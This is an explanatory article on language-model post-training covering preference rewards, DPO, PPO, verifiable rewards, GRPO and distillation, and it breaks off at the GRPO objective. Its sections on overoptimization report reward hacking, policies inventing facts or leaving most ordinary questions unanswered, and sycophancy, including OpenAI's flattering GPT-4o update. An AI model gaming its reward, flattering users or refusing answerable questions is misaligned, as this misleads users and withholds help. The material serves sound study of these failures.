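# Human preferences, verifiable rewards and distillation in language-model post-training

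## Where the training signal comes from

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of general writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model may follow with the same question about Germany and Italy. Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, turns the model into an assistant that answers "Paris". It also builds much of current models' skill in mathematics and programming.

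Post-training needs a signal of which outputs are better, and that signal can come from three sources. People, or AI systems standing in for them, can judge which of two responses they prefer. A program can check whether a response is correct. In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, can supply text or probabilities that the trained model, the student, learns to match.

### Tokens and the policy

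A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

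Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the response in order. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions in a given state. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to language models by treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The policy is therefore the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Post-training moves probability from some responses to others, whatever the signal.

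### One prompt, three signals

Suppose a policy writes two responses to the prompt "A shop cuts an $80 price by 25 percent, then raises the new price by 25 percent. What does the item cost now? Explain briefly." The first response is terse and correctly calculates $60 after the cut, then adds a quarter of $60 to get $75. The second is friendlier but wrongly says that the two changes cancel, leaving the price at $80.

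A judge comparing the terse response with the friendly one should pick the terse one, though a hurried judge might prefer the other. Developers collect many such comparisons and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model's score is called a preference reward, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy against it. Judges can respond to clarity, tone and fitness for the reader, which few programs can measure. Lambert estimates that one comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI judge.

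A checking program extracts only the final number, compares it with 75, and returns 1 for the terse response and 0 for the friendly one. This score is a verifiable reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The same program would return 1 for a response that reached $75 through two errors that cancelled out.

A teacher model can instead read the friendly response and compute the probability it would have assigned to each token. Say the policy gave the word "cancel" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01. The difference in log-probability is $\ln 0.01 - \ln 0.5 \approx -3.9$, a strong push away from that word. The "$80" at the end may draw almost no penalty, because it follows once the text has said that the changes cancel. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows this pattern with a trick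 question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher's probabilities penalised the phrases that led the student to the wrong answer, but not the answer itself. Teacher scores can locate a mistake in this way, but they don't measure whether the answer is correct, and a teacher that made the same mistake would reinforce it.

| Signal | Who supplies it | How often | Author of the scored text | What limits it |
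|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward | People or AI judges, through a reward model | Once per response | The policy, in RLHF | The reward model only approximates the judges; human judgments are expensive |
| Verifiable reward | A checking program | Once per response | The policy | The task needs an answer that a program can check; a pass or fail does not locate the error |
| Teacher's token probabilities | A stronger model | Once per token | The teacher or the student, depending on the method | The teacher's own errors; teacher and student usually need the same token vocabulary |

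How often the signal arrives affects how much compute training needs. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information per response, regardless of the response's length. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning provides a constant number of bits per response, while distillation provides more bits as the response gets longer.

### Two ways to update the policy

The simplest update is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. For one example it minimises

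$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens that come before $y_t$. The loss is large wherever the model gave the example's next token a low probability, and each training step raises that probability a little. Pretraining uses the same loss. The main difference, as Lambert explains, is that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. People once wrote most of the examples, but stronger models now write the bulk of them. SFT can raise the probability of a response in its dataset, but it has no direct means of marking a response as bad.

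Policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms most common in post-training, do have one. The policy writes responses of its own, each response receives a reward, and the parameters move in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that makes response $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for the same prompt. If the policy answers the shop question four times and succeeds once, the average reward is 0.25. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, builds its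 baseline from such a group. When all four responses fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

The policy-gradient formula uses the reward only as a number and never differentiates it, so the reward can come from a test suite as well as a neural network. But when each response gets only one number, simple versions apply the same advantage to every token, so the correct steps in a failed solution lose probability along with the faulty one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a special case of the same formula, where the advantage is always 1 and the text comes from a dataset instead of the policy.

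### The objective that most methods share

Maximising expected reward and nothing else has an awkward consequence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy by that standard puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This holds even when the reward is perfect. Most methods therefore start from an objective with a penalty:

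$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( \pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \right)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers similar to the reward model's training text, because the reward model is accurate only on such text, and it preserves some variety in those answers.

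The objective has an exact solution. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so both terms are averages over the same responses and combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of the following quantity, written without its arguments $x$ and $y$ for brevity:

$$\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \frac{r}{\beta} = \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp(r/\beta)}$$

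The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by that sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one, at the cost of an extra term that does not depend on $\pi$. The remaining average is itself a KL divergence. Such a divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

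$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the reference model answers the shop question correctly 20 percent of the time, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal policy is then right about 40 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$, about 65 percent with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9 percent with $\beta = 0.1$.

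In this example, the probability of every correct response is multiplied by the same factor, so correct responses keep the proportions they had in the reference model. A response with zero probability in the reference model would stay at zero. Language models seldom assign exactly zero, so the practical problem is that training may never sample a very rare correct response.

Training only approximates $\pi^*$, which nobody can compute directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning with verifiable rewards now turn off the KL penalty, so the objective describes current practice less well than it once did. Without the penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on correct responses, but the objective no longer determines how that probability is divided among them. The division depends on the starting model, the algorithm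 and when training stops.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence averages over its first distribution, $P$, so swapping the two distributions changes its value. With a teacher and a student, forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs and reverse KL over the student's. Suppose a teacher splits its probability almost evenly between two good answers and gives a bad one 0.001. A student that puts 0.98 on one good answer and 0.019 on the other has a forward KL of about 1.30 and a reverse KL of 0.60. A student that puts 0.4 on each good answer and 0.2 on the bad one has a forward KL of 0.22 and a reverse KL of 0.88. Forward KL thus penalizes a student for giving too little probability to answers the teacher often gives, and reverse KL for giving too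 much to answers the teacher rarely gives. The resulting tendencies are usually called mode covering and mode seeking, respectively.

These directions correspond to the two updates above. Lambert shows that the SFT loss equals the forward KL between the source of the examples and the policy, plus a constant. Maximising reward with the KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL between the policy and $\pi^*$.

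### Whose text the model trains on

Training is on-policy when the policy itself has just written the text it trains on, and off-policy when the text comes from a person, a teacher, or an old version of the model. Zhao and colleagues separate this from the distinction between online and offline training, which concerns whether new data arrives during training. Lambert notes that in work on preferences, "on-policy" often also covers text from the checkpoint at which training began. Off-policy distillation uses text that the teacher wrote, while in on-policy distillation (OPD) the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

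The difference matters because a model in use has to continue from its own words. A student trained only on a teacher's flawless solutions has not practised recovering from mistakes, so one mistake can lead to another. In a classical analysis of imitation learning, the total error can grow with the square of the sequence length, and correcting the learner on its own attempts can reduce this to linear growth. Lambert treats the result as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee.

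Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. Lambert recounts a study by Chu and colleagues that trained models to follow street directions given as north or east, then tested them on left and right. In the text-only version, reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while SFT cut it to 1.3 percent. The two methods differed in their training signal as well as in whether the model trained on its own text, so the gap cannot be attributed to on-policy text alone.

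### Success over several attempts

Ordinary accuracy counts one attempt per problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n$ responses to each problem, with $n$ at least $k$, and counting the number $c$ that pass the problem's tests:

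$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[ 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} \right]$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ all fail. With 2 correct responses out of 10, pass@5 is 0.78. The more obvious formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives 0.67 and underestimates pass@k on average.

The pass@k score can depend heavily on $k$. Codex, the early code model in that paper, solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt and 70.2 percent with a hundred. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. For one smaller model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, since more varied attempts help when only one has to succeed. Although a high pass@k does not help a user who sees a single answer and cannot check it, it does show that the model can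 produce correct solutions, which further training could make more frequent.

### Signal and algorithm are separate choices

RLHF, RLVR and distillation share much of their machinery. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the choice of a method for approximating it, and a project can go wrong in either choice. The policy gradient works with a preference reward, a checker's result or a teacher. Thinking Machines built on-policy distillation from existing reinforcement learning code by replacing the reference model with the teacher, a one-line change. A checker can also be used without the policy gradient, to select correct responses for SFT.

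Not every training method can use every kind of signal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of that field, names the restriction to preference data as its main drawback. Developers can still use a checker with DPO by pairing a response that passes with one that fails, but this reduces the checker's scores to comparisons.

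Because the choices are separate, named methods often differ in several of them at once. If RLVR beats SFT on a teacher's solutions, the advantage may come from the checker, from training on the policy's own text, or from lowering the probability of wrong responses. On-policy distillation with a policy gradient shares the last two features with RLVR, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of the signal.

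## Rewards learned from preferences

RLHF starts from a policy trained with SFT to follow instructions. Developers then fit a reward model and train the policy against it. DPO replaces both of these steps with a single loss. Both methods assume the same link between a judge's choices and a numerical reward.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the judge preferred. The reward model is a language model with a new final layer, which outputs one score instead of probabilities for the next token.

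Judges give choices, not scores, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ in a form equivalent to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

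Suppose a reward model scores the terse, correct answer to the shop question at 1.5 and the friendly, wrong one at 0.5. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that 73 percent of judgments will favour the terse answer. If the gap were 2, it would predict 88 percent, and if the gap were zero, 50 percent.

Training minimises the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

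$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the terse answer and 1.31 if the judge chose the friendly one. The first label raises the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, and the second lowers it with a gradient of size 0.73. If 100 people judge the pair and 73 choose the terse answer, the gradients cancel ($73 \times 0.27 = 27 \times 0.73$) and the gap stays at 1. The fitted gap therefore measures how unevenly the judges split, not how much better one response is in any other sense.

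A reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, because adding 10 to the scores of both responses in a comparison would change neither the predictions nor the loss. The Bradley-Terry model also cannot represent every pattern of choice. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can match all three preferences.

### Training the policy with PPO

The classic algorithm for the last step of RLHF is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Wolf and colleagues give the reward for one response as

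$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of this reward over the policy's own responses is the KL-penalized objective from the previous section. For example, if a response has a score of 2 and the policy is now 20 times as likely as the reference model to write it, then with $\beta = 0.1$ its reward is $2 - 0.1 \times \ln 20 \approx 1.7$.

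PPO adds a value model and a limit on policy updates to the basic policy gradient. The value model is an extra network that predicts the response's reward from the text so far, and this prediction serves as the baseline. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. It compares each token's current probability with its probability at sampling, and once a favoured token has become, say, 20 percent more likely, further increases no longer improve the objective. Training takes more memory and is more complex because it needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model together. GRPO drops the value model.

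### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the optimal policy for the same objective, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Substituting the policy under training for $\pi^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy:

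$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The policy now acts as its own reward model, and a response's score is $\beta$ times its log-ratio $h(y)$, the log of the factor by which the response's probability has grown. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score gap of 1 between the preferred and rejected responses means the odds of the preferred one against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. For a preferred response of 200 tokens, this requires raising each token's probability by only about 5 percent.

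DPO also needs no value model or sampling during training, so it is much simpler to run than PPO. But the derivation guarantees the same optimum only when the data cover the possible responses and the policy can fit them. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. PPO keeps sampling, so a response that becomes common gets a score, even if the score is wrong, whereas ordinary DPO never scores the updated policy's responses.

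The loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. It is the same when the preferred response's log-ratio is −5 and the rejected one's is −15 as when they are 5 and −5. In the first case, both responses have become less likely, and the probability they lost has gone to responses that nobody compared. Developers can reduce this problem by sampling new pairs from the current policy, collecting judgments on them and training again, but this gives up part of DPO's simplicity.

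Training without a reward model can also optimize too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, much as they do in RLHF with a reward model.

### Who makes the judgments

In RLHF, AI systems now often make the preference judgments instead of humans. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, all judged by the company's own model DeepSeek-V3. Because AI judges can favour whichever response comes first, DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order. The developers averaged the four results and kept only pairs with a clear difference. To reduce length bias, they also balanced the lengths of preferred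 and rejected responses across the dataset. DeepSeek-V3 judged only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. The developers trained a separate safety model to classify responses, using 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

Cost explains much of the change. At Lambert's estimated prices, four judgments on each of those 66,000 pairs would cost at least $264,000 from people and under $2,640 from an AI judge.

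On ordinary prompts, AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports that human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80 percent of the time on 300 samples. People and AI judges agreed close to 80 percent of the time, and one pairing reached 90 percent. AI judges agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time, which suggests that a second AI judge adds less independent information than a second person would.

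Expert material is harder to judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best AI judge, GPT-5-Thinking, matched the majority of three experts on 75.3 percent of 100 samples. Its Cohen's kappa was a moderate 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote of three AI judges did no better, at 69.2 percent.

Human judgments are an imperfect standard. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without AI tools reproduced 81 percent of carefully verified human labels on objective questions, while AI judges under human guidance reproduced 87 percent. On subjective questions, the figures were 76 and 77 percent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no settled opinion to report. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators,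 the majority judgment on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

For training, the direction of a judge's errors matters more than its agreement rate. If the errors are random, the fitted reward gaps shrink but usually keep their order. If they always favour the same feature, the reward model learns to reward that feature. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found such a bias towards Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists). Two people preferred the formatted version of a response in 57 percent of their verdicts, while four of five AI judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The sample was only 30 pairs, but policies learn this kind of formatting in practice.

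### Optimizing past the point of improvement

A reward model is a proxy for the judges whose preferences it learned, and a policy that raises the proxy's score far enough can become worse by the judges' own standard, which is called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the first careful measurements of this effect. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

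They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy, and $\beta'$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$ and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula for this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

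Part of the effect comes from selecting responses whose scores are high because of random error. If a proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance, then a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The average gain in quality is therefore smaller than the gain in score but still positive, so this error cannot explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Wolf and colleagues point to another cause, the policy's drift away from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

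Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In an idealized model where true rewards are independent and normally distributed, they prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $s$ is the spread of the true rewards, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the bound. Data helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by about 40 percent if $p$ is 1.

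Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses, so the rule still needs to be tested on policies trained with reinforcement learning.

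In reinforcement learning runs with a KL penalty, the decline can be mild. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families against proxies of similar size. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off. By the end, 41 to 66 percent of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in the gold score.

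How the policies gained this unearned reward depended on the proxy. Two reward models with the same measured accuracy can push a policy towards opposite faults. Wang and colleagues used one proxy built on Qwen and one built on Llama, and both correctly predicted 79.8 percent of held-out comparisons. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in response to 97 to 100 percent of questions about nonexistent studies, laws and towns, compared with 83 to 95 percent after SFT. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so for only 17 to 30 percent, but they also stopped answering most ordinary factual questions, leaving 67 to 98 percent unanswered and often explaining how to look the answer up.

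DeepSeek-AI encountered the problem in a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The model's second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps and used checking programs for mathematics, code and logic. The developers added general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because they had found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. A plot in the paper's supplement shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. The supplement attributes such failures to systematic errors in the reward model. It does not compare different numbers of steps, so 400 is a practical choice that may not be optimal. In training the earlier DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks.

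### Length and formatting

Preference training is known to make answers longer, more heavily formatted and less varied. Wang and colleagues compared training runs that differed only in their random seed to estimate how much of the unearned reward was associated with length. The share was 14 to 30 percent, and it was highest where responses had grown most, from 218 to 847 tokens. The estimate is a correlation and overlaps with the effect of formatting, since lists also add length.

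They also examined public checkpoints of Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Formatting became more common by 15 to 24 percentage points between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, then stayed flat through the final stage, which used verifiable rewards. This is consistent with preference training causing the increase, although the data and prompts also changed between stages.

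### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated or implied belief when the belief is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when RLHF makes it more common. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let $p$ be the reference model's probability of agreeing. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over correcting ones. The optimal policy changes the probability of agreement by

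$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

If agreeing responses all score 1, correcting ones all score 0, and the reference model agrees 30 percent of the time, the optimal policy agrees about 54 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 76 percent with $\beta = 0.5$. If the reference model almost never agrees, there is little agreement to amplify, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. When $\beta$ is small, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can dominate $m_1$, even if agreeing responses score lower on average.

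Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses equals the log-odds that judges prefer one to the other. Agreeing responses therefore score higher on average than corrections exactly when the average log-odds of judges choosing agreement are positive. This average can be negative even if most judges prefer agreement on most pairs. If judges choose agreement 60 percent of the time on nine pairs and 1 percent of the time on a tenth, the average is slightly negative because the preference for correction on the tenth pair is so strong.

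Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Best-of-$n$ selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

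Wang and colleagues found no such growth; the tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer stayed within 9 percentage points of its level after SFT. The two results are consistent because their proxies neither rewarded nor penalized sycophancy. The proxies gave responses about the same score whether or not they followed the wrong answer, while the gold models scored those that followed it much lower. Whether RLHF increases sycophancy thus depends on the reward model and the prompts.

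On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

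OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update. The episode shows that a trial based on user approval can miss a fault that users like, but because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear how much the ratings alone contributed to the sycophancy.

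### What reduces overoptimization

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, but it may do little more than slow training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result could depend on training settings. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty for the plateau in their runs, and a looser penalty did produce a small decline.

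Another safeguard is an ensemble, which combines several reward models in the hope that they won't all overrate the same response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early example. A cautious ensemble uses the lowest of the models' scores. An ensemble fails when its models share a bias, which is likely if they were trained on the same judgments.

As the policy changes, its responses become less like those the reward model was trained on, and collecting new labels addresses this problem. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds in which they sampled new responses, labelled them with a gold model, retrained the reward model and optimized the policy again. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives.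 Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the most robust choice, because policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover.

Wang and colleagues tested a method that uses trusted judgments for only some responses. During training, they replaced the proxy scores of those responses with gold scores and subtracted a penalty when the proxy score had been far too high. They compared this method with a length penalty and with an ensemble that took the lower of two proxy scores. AI judges from a different model family then compared each final policy with the SFT model on 300 prompts.

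| Training condition | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward only | 66.6% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two proxies | 61.4% |
| Gold checks on 2% of responses, large fines | 67.2% |
| Gold checks on 20% of responses, small fines | 71.4% |
| Gold checks where two proxies disagree most (about 5–8% of responses) | 73.1% |

Two common repairs, a length penalty and an ensemble, both did worse than no repair. Responses shrank to 152 tokens with the length penalty and grew to 728 with the ensemble. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, partly because rare, large penalties make the training signal erratic. The models were small. A developer without a trusted gold model would have to pay for judgments from humans or a stronger AI instead.

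The same group has since looked for a way to judge a repair before a full training run. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample responses from the current policy and score them with the old and the new reward model. If longer responses gain more from the change than shorter responses to the same prompt, the group predicts that length will grow. Shapira and colleagues' result for sycophancy follows the same logic. The forecasts got the direction right for all 20 changes on which they were consistent across starting policies, and they explained 82 percent of the measured change in length and formatting. Forecasts of the gap between proxy and gold scores ranked the repairs almost perfectly over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, so a repair that looks good in a short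 trial can still fail in a longer run.

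## Rewards from automatic checks

RLVR removes the learned reward model and its exploitable errors, but the checking program that replaces it can make errors of its own.

### How a program checks a response

In mathematics, the model is prompted to put its final answer in a fixed place, usually inside a typesetting command that draws a box. The checker extracts the contents of the box, converts them to a standard form and compares them with a reference answer. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert gives the example of adding up the primes below 20, where the checker looks for 77.

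For code, the checker runs the model's program on inputs with known outputs. In Lambert's example, a function for Fibonacci numbers must return 55 for the tenth. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Instruction-following tasks often have a rule to check instead of a reference answer. If a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points and no commas, a program can count both, but those counts don't measure the quality of the points.

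Some checkers use more than two scores. The one in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) gives 1 for a correct boxed answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing box.

Developers can also change the questions to suit the checker. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open RLVR system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer has the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the rewritten question asks for $a+b+c$. This avoids most errors in reading formulas, but it can let a wrong answer through because different expressions can have the same sum. For example, $(3+\sqrt{5})/2$ and $(2+\sqrt{5})/3$ both give 10.

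### GRPO

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, as described earlier, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes 8 responses and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. If only one response were correct, it would get +2.65, so a correct response has a stronger effect when correct responses are rarer.

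As with the earlier group of four, the policy learns nothing from a group of 8 wrong or 8 correct responses, because every advantage is zero. Adding a score for format changes this. If all 8 answers are wrong and 2 of them also lack a box, the three-level checker above gives the 6 boxed answers an advantage of +0.58 and the other 2 an advantage of −1.73. The policy then learns to box its answers, but it still learns nothing about the mathematics.

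The full objective, as *DeepSeek-R1* states it, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

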